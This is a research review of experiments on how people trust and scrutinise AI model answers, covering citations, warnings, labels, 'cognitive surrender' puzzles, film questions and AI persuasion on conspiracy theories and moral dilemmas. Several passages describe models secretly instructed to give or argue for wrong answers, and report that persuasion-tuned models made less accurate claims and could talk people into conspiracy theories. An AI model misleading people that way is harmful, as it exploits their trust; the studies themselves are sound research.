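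People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the same answers without them. So links raised both trust and engagement, but the extra engagement did not lead people to trust answers with bad links less. One reason may be that a broken link does not make a claim false, and the text was the same in both versions. References had a significant effect on trust for only three of the nine topics.

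In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT any ten questions. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant citations, while others got citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants could see its web address only by moving the mouse over it.

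People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. That comparison treated about 3,040 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten, so the result is less certain than it looks.

People hovered over a citation for only 9.77% of the answers that had one, and those who checked tended to report less trust. As with the optional verification button, this may be because people who already had doubts checked more.

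Ding and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that even random citations raised trust. People rated answers with random citations below those with relevant ones. When people had checked random citations, their average rating was 7.55 out of 10, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73). Since the bracketed numbers looked the same in both versions, only people who checked could have known that a citation was irrelevant. Finding a few irrelevant citations may have been enough to lower their trust in later answers too.

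People often don't open sources in more ordinary settings either. In a user study of several chat assistants, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people used references most in ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% and clicked about 12%. They were still highly satisfied with the answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked real searches and found that when a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits.

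People clicked an ordinary search result on 15% of visits to pages without an Overview, but comparing this with the figure for pages with one would exaggerate any loss of scrutiny. Without an Overview, people usually have to click to get the answer. An Overview puts the answer on the page, so people who click are more likely to be checking it or looking for more detail. Google may also show Overviews for some kinds of questions more than others.

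People can also cite a source without checking it. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people wrote essays with the help of an assistant that displayed its sources in one of four ways. Their essays averaged about five and a half citations whichever display they had. That number doesn't show whether they had compared the sources with the assistant's claims.

### General warnings

Companies often place a general warning near an assistant's answers, such as a reminder that it can make mistakes. The results of two experiments on these warnings seem to conflict, but the difference may come from whether the answers were true.

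In the first of two German studies of sunscreen advice published in 2026, 508 adults read a conversation in which a chatbot called ChatAI explained the use of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources and possible quality problems. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy readers found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

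Fifty-five percent of participants failed a later question about the disclaimer. Excluding them did not change the result, so inattention does not fully explain it. Participants' existing attitudes toward chatbots were much more closely related to their ratings.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people judge 18 answers from ChatGPT. A third of the answers were true, a third contained subtle falsehoods and a third obvious ones. For example, the true answer about what color the sun looks from space was white, the subtle falsehood was pale violet and the obvious one was neon green. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might be inaccurate.

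| Type of answer | Accuracy rating without a warning (1–5) | Accuracy rating with a warning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers but not of true ones, so it seems to have helped people tell them apart. They may have read more closely, or given more weight to doubts they already had. The effect was small, and participants had to rate each answer's accuracy, which encouraged them to be careful.

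The disclaimer in the German study may have had little effect because the chatbot's information about sunscreen was correct, and warnings may mainly affect how people judge false statements. But warnings on false statements don't always work either. The small warning icon on Liao and Sundar's false health advice did not lower trust. The size of the warning and people's attention to it probably matter too.

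### AI, human and expert labels

The second sunscreen study gave 1,059 German adults equivalent information, attributed either to a chatbot called ChatAI or to a scientist called "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt." On seven-point scales, people rated the professor as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11) and the professor's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96).

Li and Aral also found that people trusted identical information less when it appeared as AI search results than as ordinary search results, although this difference did not hold up in one of their checks. These results are evidence against the idea that people generally treat "AI" as a mark of authority. They do not show that people examined the AI version more closely, because neither comparison varied the quality of the information.

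A label can change how people rate a message without changing how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about its author.

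The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, not a significant difference (95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. The labels also didn't reliably change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they wanted to share it. Most people believed the label they saw, so disbelief does not explain the result. Older people, though, responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

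Supporters of such labels hope they will encourage critical thinking. This experiment could not test that either, because everyone assigned to a policy read the same message. Both labels also described the author as an expert, and Gallegos and colleagues had instructed GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsements in the messages. Because the text itself already contained so many signs of expertise, a label above it may have had little further effect.

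When people talk to real advisers, the advisers differ in what they write as well as in how they are labeled. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and they wrote their own messages, so the AI may have been more persuasive because of what it wrote. In another of the paper's experiments, a conversation with the AI persuaded people more than a single line giving its answer, so the AI label could not have accounted for all of its influence.

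### Claimed credentials and the law

An assistant can also claim a credential, for example by introducing itself as a doctor. Even a small title can make a human speaker seem more credible. In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), people from 27 countries found medical posts on X more credible when the writer's display name included "Dr." or "MD." The two titles had about the same effect.

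A person with a medical title is usually a licensed doctor, with training that most people lack. It is reasonable to give their advice more weight, even if this leads some readers to check it less. The same title on a chatbot would be misleading, because the chatbot has no license. The experiments described here do not establish whether people would check a chatbot's advice less if it claimed to have one.

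California has restricted such claims without waiting for that evidence. Its law, AB 489, was officially recorded on October 11, 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 489* (2025), and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to an advisory from the California Board of Psychology. The text in LegiScan's *CA AB489* prohibits AI products and their advertising from using words or letters that imply that a licensed human professional is providing health care or advice, and makes each use a separate violation.

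The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, gave chatbots that pose as nurses, doctors or psychologists as examples of what the bill was meant to stop. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis written before the bill passed, the relevant licensing board could go to court to stop violations.

The law covers false impressions about who is giving the advice, not how well the advice is supported. A chatbot that calls itself "Dr. Lee, MD" while giving medical advice would probably break it, but one that clearly identifies itself as AI and writes "clinical studies show" without naming a study probably would not.

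Bonta's later bill, AB 1979, addresses scrutiny more directly. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the July 2026 version would require health facilities, clinics and group practices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when software informs a patient's care. That requirement would not cover someone asking a chatbot for medical advice at home.

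## Does having an assistant's answer at hand stop people from thinking for themselves?

Companies can add or remove links, warnings and a confident tone, but an answer might lower scrutiny without any of them. Someone wondering whether yesterday's rice is safe to eat has to think about germs and heat, or look the matter up. Once an assistant has answered, even with a plain "yes," they can stop. Two sets of experiments from 2026 found that people often adopt an assistant's wrong answers, but it is less clear whether they do so because they have stopped thinking.

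### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants tried seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the bat-and-ball puzzle. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right one that takes some work. These puzzles suit a study of scrutiny because people can check an answer in their heads. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the two items cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, which is 10 cents too much.

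In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone. Another 238 could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It briefly explained each answer, and its wrong answers sounded confident.

People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the assistant's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Shaw and Nave take this pattern, in which people's accuracy rises and falls with the assistant's, as the sign of cognitive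 surrender.

The 79.8% figure exaggerates the assistant's influence, because many people would have reached the tempting wrong answer anyway. If the people who opened the chat would otherwise have done as well as the people working alone, about 46 of every 100 who saw a wrong answer would have been right without it. The fall in accuracy implies that about 27 of those 46 answered wrongly because they saw it. About 80 of the 100 gave the assistant's answer, so roughly 53 of those 80 would have been wrong on their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, makes the general point that agreement with an AI system doesn't show how its advice changed people's behavior.

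People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77.0% against 65.3% for people working alone. Some of that extra confidence was justified, because the assistant, which was right about half the time, raised its users' overall accuracy to about 51%, some 5 points above that of people working alone. But their confidence was about 12 points higher, and it did not reliably fall when the assistant gave them more wrong answers.

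### Surrender, offloading and "System 3"

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, the reasoning that an AI system does outside the person's brain. System 3 can support or replace the other two.

They use this idea to distinguish surrender, in which the AI's answer replaces the person's own reasoning, from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning. An accountant who adds up figures with a calculator is offloading, because the accountant still decides which figures to add and whether the total looks plausible.

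The experiments measured this distinction only roughly. Across all three, Shaw and Nave looked at the puzzles where people opened the chat and the assistant was wrong. They counted following the wrong answer as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading (19.7%). In the other 7.1%, people rejected the answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

The definitions of surrendering and offloading concern how people reach an answer, but the measure uses only the answer they gave. Someone who worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake as the assistant would therefore count as surrendering. Offloading would include people who had solved the puzzle before opening the chat and so had handed nothing over.

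*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies the same distinction to students. It reports that generative AI reduced both the time they spent on math problems and the knowledge they gained, and interprets this as surrender on a large scale. Less study time and less learning are better signs of reduced thinking than wrong answers are, but the students were learning to solve problems rather than judging advice.

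It is also unclear whether a third system is needed to explain the results. Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarizes Shaw and Nave as arguing that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The puzzle experiments did not measure that. Chaiken's older model could explain the same behavior as people relying on a rule of thumb such as "the AI is usually right."

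### Time pressure, incentives and feedback

The second experiment had 485 participants, about half of whom had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone could use the assistant except on one randomly placed puzzle, which served as a baseline. Participants with the time limit opened the chat slightly less often than those without one (49.9% of puzzles against 53.9%) and followed wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance on the assistant.

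Time pressure reduced people's accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the assistant, and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. Under time pressure, people who used the chat at least twice got 71.3% right when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. A reliable assistant could therefore more than offset this loss of accuracy, while an unreliable one could make it much worse.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

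| Result | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening the chat | 80.0% | 57.7% |

People with incentives and feedback followed more right advice and less wrong advice, so they had not simply become suspicious of the assistant. In the last two rows, d′, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong, is 0.31 without incentives and feedback and 1.22 with them. This is likely because more of the people with incentives and feedback solved the puzzles themselves and could recognize a wrong answer.

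But a wrong assistant lowered people's accuracy at least as much when they had incentives and feedback. Without incentives and feedback, accuracy fell about 12 points, from 42.4% with no assistant to 30.7% with a wrong one. With them, it fell about 19 points, from 64.2% to 45.5%. People rejected more wrong advice in that case, but more of them would also have answered correctly without an assistant, so there were more right answers to lose. The no-assistant figures came from a single puzzle per person, so the larger drop may be due to chance.

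Shaw and Nave intended feedback to help distinguish surrender from a rule of thumb that AI is usually right. People using that rule should follow the assistant less after learning that it has made mistakes. They did follow wrong advice less often, which is consistent with the rule of thumb. They still followed it more than half the time, but six or seven puzzles gave them few chances to learn how unreliable the assistant was. Because the same people received both money and feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

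### The disappearance of "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's experiments mainly measured whether people were right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) also measured whether people declined to answer. In its five experiments, 3,132 participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

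Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models often answered correctly, but all three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, but provide little evidence of how often current assistants give them.

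In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask one. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment replaced it with stored answers. The rates were then 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments also tested incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. They were told these rules once at the start in the third experiment, and were reminded before every question in the fourth. In the fifth, the AI's answer appeared whether or not participants wanted it.

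| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no incentives | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, incentives | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no incentives | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, incentives | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no incentives | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, incentives | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that incentives would make people decline more often, but AI would weaken this effect. They found no reliable sign of that weakening in any of the three experiments. Incentives did make people use the AI somewhat less. In the fourth experiment, people asked it about 4.5 of the six questions on average when money was at stake, and 5.3 when it wasn't.

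The money at stake was small, but judging from the figures for the fourth experiment, people with the AI lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without it.

The third experiment also recorded confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without incentives, people's confidence averaged 29.6 without AI, close to their accuracy of 28%. With AI, their confidence rose to 75.9 while their accuracy fell to 10%. When incentives were offered, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

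This confidence explains why incentives did so little to bring back "I don't know" answers. Someone who gains 10 cents for a right answer and loses 10 cents for a wrong one should answer whenever they are more than 50% sure, so people who were about 74% sure had good reason to answer. Their mistake was believing the AI, and the payment rule didn't help them judge whether to believe it.

The results are also harder to interpret because Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank responses and random typing as declining to answer, along with "I don't know." Some people without AI may therefore have been skipping questions to save effort. An AI answer gives such people something to copy, so the number who decline can fall without anyone thinking less.

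The scoring also let people without AI earn points with a sensible guess. "A car" counted as correct for the question about the vehicle, and "green" for the one about the turtle, while a person who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" would presumably be wrong. The fall in accuracy therefore does not mean that people gave up that much knowledge.

"Green" was also one of the three stored AI answers about the turtle. Another stored answer described white football uniforms with blue trim, and "white" was accepted as correct. Someone who copied every stored answer would therefore score roughly 6% to 11%. Without incentives, people with AI scored 7% to 11%, about what we would expect if nearly everyone copied.

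Such heavy copying is unusual. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people typically give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way toward an adviser's answer. But that finding is about people who already have an opinion, and many people have no opinion about the color of a cartoon turtle.

The automatic answers in the fifth experiment are also relevant to how researchers should study surrender. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Shaw believes researchers should let people choose whether to consult a live assistant, because showing them an AI-written answer is not the same. That choice may matter for puzzles people can solve themselves, but for the film questions, people almost never declined to answer, whether or not they had asked for the AI's answer.

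### Who resists wrong answers

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were much less likely to follow a wrong answer after opening the chat. If one person would follow wrong answers 80% of the time, the estimates imply that a similar person who scored one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test would follow them about 48% of the time. A similar person with one standard deviation more trust in AI would follow them about 93% of the time.

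People high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, did better when the assistant was wrong, partly because they opened the chat less often. Once they opened it, they were not reliably less likely to follow wrong advice. In the second experiment, only trust in AI reliably predicted whether people followed the assistant after opening the chat. When Shaw and Nave combined the three experiments, people with higher need for cognition or fluid intelligence were more likely to reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle, and people with more trust in AI were less likely to.

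*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) also cites several earlier studies in which people high in need for cognition relied less on wrong AI recommendations. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser and found that those high in need for cognition were the best at resisting persuasion.

The link with fluid intelligence suggests that ability matters as well as effort. The link with trust could run in either direction because, as in the experiment on warm chatbots, participants rated their trust only after finishing.

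### Less thinking, or thinking that failed?

A person who adopts a wrong answer may not have checked it, or may have checked it and missed the error. The best evidence that people check less is the estimate that about 27 of every 100 people who saw a wrong answer to a puzzle got the puzzle wrong but would have solved it alone. Lack of ability therefore does not explain their mistake. But the assistant also gave a short explanation for its answer, and some of them may have compared this explanation with their own reasoning and decided that the assistant was right.

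The film questions are weaker evidence about thinking, because nobody can work out the color of a turtle in a film by reasoning. People could only remember the color or look it up, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up. Whether it is reasonable to follow advice also depends on what a person could know at the time. Participants didn't know that the AI's answers were usually wrong, so those errors don't rule out sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they do.

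Neither paper reports a direct measure of scrutiny. Both recorded how often people consulted the AI, but people can consult it to check their own answers. Shaw and Nave predicted that people who surrender would give shorter justifications, and they listed response times among their outcomes, but their main results don't include justification length or response times.

Some evidence suggests that people consult other sources less when they have an AI answer. Yazan and colleagues note that in the medical experiment on hedging, people with AI answers checked other sources less than people without them. However, as with Google's AI Overviews, people without an AI answer may have used other sources to find an answer rather than check one. Yazan and colleagues also describe work by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which people using ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people using Google but performed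 just as well.

How closely people check an assistant's answer probably also depends on the kind of mistake it contains. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. In the puzzle experiments, the assistant's wrong answer was often the one people had already thought of, so they had little reason to look closely. They might have checked more if the assistant had given an unexpected answer, such as that the ball cost 40 cents.

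Both papers repeated their main result in new samples, but neither seems to have an independent replication yet. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is still unknown whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the AI were usually right.

Neither team tested whether tone mattered. Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and examine them less, but they did not compare confident answers with plain or hesitant ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Shaw and Nave also did not test whether humanlike cues cause surrender. The stored film answers also sounded sure, and many added invented details. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer once they had one, or did not feel doubt because the text was fluent.

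An AI's recommendation can influence people even without an explanation. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that an AI's moral advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none. Absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive, so people seem to read the reasons closely enough to notice absurd ones. *Graphionale* (2026) cites earlier findings that people reason more analytically when a system doesn't recommend an answer, so its own experiment showed people the AI's reasoning and left the conclusion to them.

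## When an assistant changes someone's mind, do its arguments do the work?

Assistants usually give reasons for their answers, and those reasons could change someone's mind in two ways. People may weigh the reasons and find them good, which is the central route. Or they may see figures and technical terms and conclude that the assistant must know the subject. In that case, the reasons work as an authority cue, and a bad argument that looked the same would be just as persuasive.

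It can be hard to tell whether an assistant's arguments or its signs of authority persuaded a reader. Suppose the assistant adds to its answer about the rice that heating food to 75°C kills most bacteria within a minute. A reader who becomes more confident might have weighed that figure, or might only have been impressed that the answer included one.

### Conversations without facts

The best evidence that arguments matter comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In 2024, three psychologists reported that talking with an AI model made people believe such theories less, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand then removed features of these conversations one at a time to see which ones the effect depended on.

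Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model that argued against it, and rated their belief again. The first experiment used GPT-4 and 1,290 US adults.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be as brief as it could | 13.8 |
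| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or reasoning differed reliably from the standard one. In that version, the AI still said that the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. Two further versions, which changed how the researchers measured belief, also made no reliable difference. However, each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so the study could have missed smaller ones.

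The brief version had about half as many words as the standard one and was at least as persuasive, so the amount of text doesn't explain the effect, even though length can work as a cue. In a second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the person's theory reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a conversation about an unrelated topic. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on building rapport over several turns.

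A 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues, cited by Costello and colleagues, shows that the effect doesn't depend on people's ideas about machines, such as the idea that they are neutral. People changed their beliefs about as much when they thought they were talking to a human expert. But an expert is an authority too, so people could have been deferring in both cases. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. Still, the conversations lowered belief by 10.7 points even among people whose trust was well below average.

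These results are hard to explain if friendliness or fluent prose accounts for most of the persuasion, because the version without facts was no less friendly and presumably just as fluent. But they don't establish that people weighed the facts. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to avoid facts also removed most mentions of sources and expert consensus. Across the conversations, belief fell more when the AI's first message relied more on facts and rebuttals (4.9 points per standard deviation), but also when it cited more sources and experts (3.2 points). The difference between these two figures could be due to chance. The version without facts may therefore have been less persuasive partly because it had fewer authority cues.

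The experiments also never tested bad evidence. Replacing relevant facts with irrelevant ones should make the AI less persuasive if people weigh the facts, but should make little difference if they only notice that facts are present.

Some signs suggest that people did weigh the AI's arguments. In data from one of the 2024 experiments, people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence changed their minds more, but they answered those questions about 12 days after the conversation. When asked what had persuaded them, most people whose belief fell credited the AI's facts and logic, though people are not always right about what persuaded them.

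### More claims and more errors

Facts also seem to matter in politics. Costello and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2025), who studied elections in Canada and Poland and found that AI canvassers became much less persuasive when they could not make factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested many models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The most effective strategy was to tell the model to use a lot of facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

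This could happen whether people check the claims or just count them. Suppose one message makes 10 claims, of which 8 are accurate, and another makes 20, of which 13 are accurate. Someone who accepts every claim will be more impressed by the second message. But so might someone who discards every error, because 13 accurate claims would remain, compared with 8 in the first. A careful reader who found seven errors would probably trust the rest of the message less, but most readers have no quick way to find them.

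Another 2026 paper, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, reports that language models can also effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Unsound arguments can evidently persuade people, so the success of fact-filled messages doesn't show that people have checked the facts.

### Logical text and careful readers

Assistants rely on logic even when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, using opening questions from Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and general explanations. One of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the persuasive techniques in each reply. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the AI's turns, compared with 22.6% of popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. Human commenters relied more on negative emotion and personal experience.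 The models' techniques varied by subject, and in conversations about mental health the most common was encouragement.

Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that AI persuasion works mostly through the central route, while human persuasion leans toward the peripheral one. But the routes describe what a reader does with a message, not what it contains. In the 1981 experiment on comprehensive exams, students with nothing at stake heard arguments full of statistics and still relied on the source. A logical text gives people something to weigh, but it may also persuade those who only notice that it looks logical. The audit involved no human readers, so it could not show which of these happens.

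When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the models appealed to logic more often but invited people to reflect in under 4% of turns, down from about 21%. An assistant that is trying to persuade may therefore offer more reasons and less encouragement to think about them.

Average persuasiveness can't show which route people took either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI with human persuaders. The two were about equally persuasive on average, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). For the effect of AI persuasion compared with no message at all, Jones and colleagues give a typical range of 5 to 15 percentage points in similar studies.

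The individual studies differed a lot, and they used models no newer than early 2025. More recent work cited by Jones and colleagues suggests that AI can match or exceed expert human persuaders. The studies also measured almost nothing except the outcome, which is a more important limitation for the question of scrutiny. If an AI persuaded people with logic and a human persuaded them equally well with emotion, the average difference would be close to zero. Hölbling and colleagues call for research on the psychological processes involved.

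### Moral advice with and without reasons

If an assistant's arguments are what change people's minds, its advice should be less persuasive without them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, using a moral dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. In May 2023, the researchers had 1,269 people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, then judge whether pushing the stranger would be right.

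ChatGPT had written all the advice in December 2022. Some participants read its full answer, while others read only the recommendation. The researchers also told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser. The table shows the share of participants who said pushing the stranger was right.

| Adviser, and whether the advice included reasons | Advised in favor | Advised against | Gap (points) |
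|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 |

Participants' judgments depended heavily on which advice they received, but adding reasons did not make the advice more influential. Any differences were small enough to be chance. The same was true for the moral adviser, so this seems to be how people take moral advice in general, not just from AI. Wolff's doctoral dissertation likewise found no meaningful difference in influence between AI and human moral advice across four studies.

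On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated advice with reasons about 0.65 points more plausible than advice without them, whichever adviser gave it. But the reasons didn't make people more likely to follow the advice. We should therefore be cautious about relying on people's own accounts of what persuaded them, including the accounts of those who said facts changed their minds about conspiracy theories.

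Krügel and colleagues suggest that a moral dilemma is uncomfortable, so people accept any advice that gets them out of it and justify the choice afterward. Their evidence is that people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it more plausible than people who followed the same advice from the moral adviser, as if to make up for ChatGPT's lower moral authority. They argue that random assignment makes other explanations unlikely, but this comparison left out everyone who rejected the advice, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. People who follow an adviser they don't regard as an authority may be the ones who liked its advice most. The published version, *Justification optional*, says more cautiously that advice "might" offer people an easy way out.

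A simpler possibility is that participants learned nothing new from the reasons. Anyone advised to sacrifice one person to save five can work out why, and the objection to pushing someone to their death is also familiar. Participants who saw only the recommendation may have supplied the reasons themselves. People who believe a conspiracy theory, by contrast, may never have heard the specific facts that count against it. That could explain why removing reasons made a large difference in the conspiracy experiments and none in the moral dilemma ones.

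### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested persuasion on questions that have correct answers. In four experiments, people first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated how confident they were. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the pool. (It goes down.)

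Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. On the fifth, it argued against the person's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the person switched.

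In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with the assistant. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, they switched answers 95% of the time if the assistant had always been right earlier, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In a second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

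The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. Each student's fifth question was the one they had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some students talked with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer. The table shows how often students switched to the wrong answer.

| How the assistant gave its advice | Always right before | Always wrong before |
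|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students who had seen the assistant fail four times mostly stopped following it. Without feedback, when they had a correct answer and were about 95% sure of it, they still gave it up nearly half the time. (The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance.) Similarly, Landes and colleagues found that an AI's past performance did not affect how persuasive its advice on everyday moral dilemmas was.

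Feedback could have protected the students without making them scrutinize the arguments. Someone who has learned that an adviser is always wrong can reject its next answer without reading the argument. The results for hints support this explanation, because feedback reduced reliance on the bad adviser there too, even though the hints contained no argument to weigh. Feedback seems to have changed how much the students trusted the assistant, but it isn't clear that it changed how closely they read its arguments.

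Jones and colleagues predicted that an unreliable assistant would make people think harder, as doubts about a speaker's honesty did in Priester and Petty's experiments. True arguments should then have had a larger advantage over false ones when the assistant had a bad record. In the first experiment, the advantage was, if anything, smaller with the always-wrong assistant than with the always-right one. It was larger with an assistant that was right half the time than with the always-wrong one. That makes sense if people can follow a simple rule when an adviser is consistently bad but have to judge each answer for themselves when it is inconsistent. However, the samples were small and most of these comparisons were weak.

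Students sometimes noticed problems without acting on them. In the second experiment, they estimated that the always-wrong assistant had made more mistakes than the always-right one, even though nobody had told them the answers, but they followed both equally often on the last question. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed it 61% of the time.

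In the third experiment, conversations persuaded people far more than hints did (42% against 17%), and the fourth experiment may help explain why. It compared advice from GPT-5 with advice from other participants, and gave feedback to all 263 people advised. On the last question, people switched 90% of the time if the AI had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a reliable difference.

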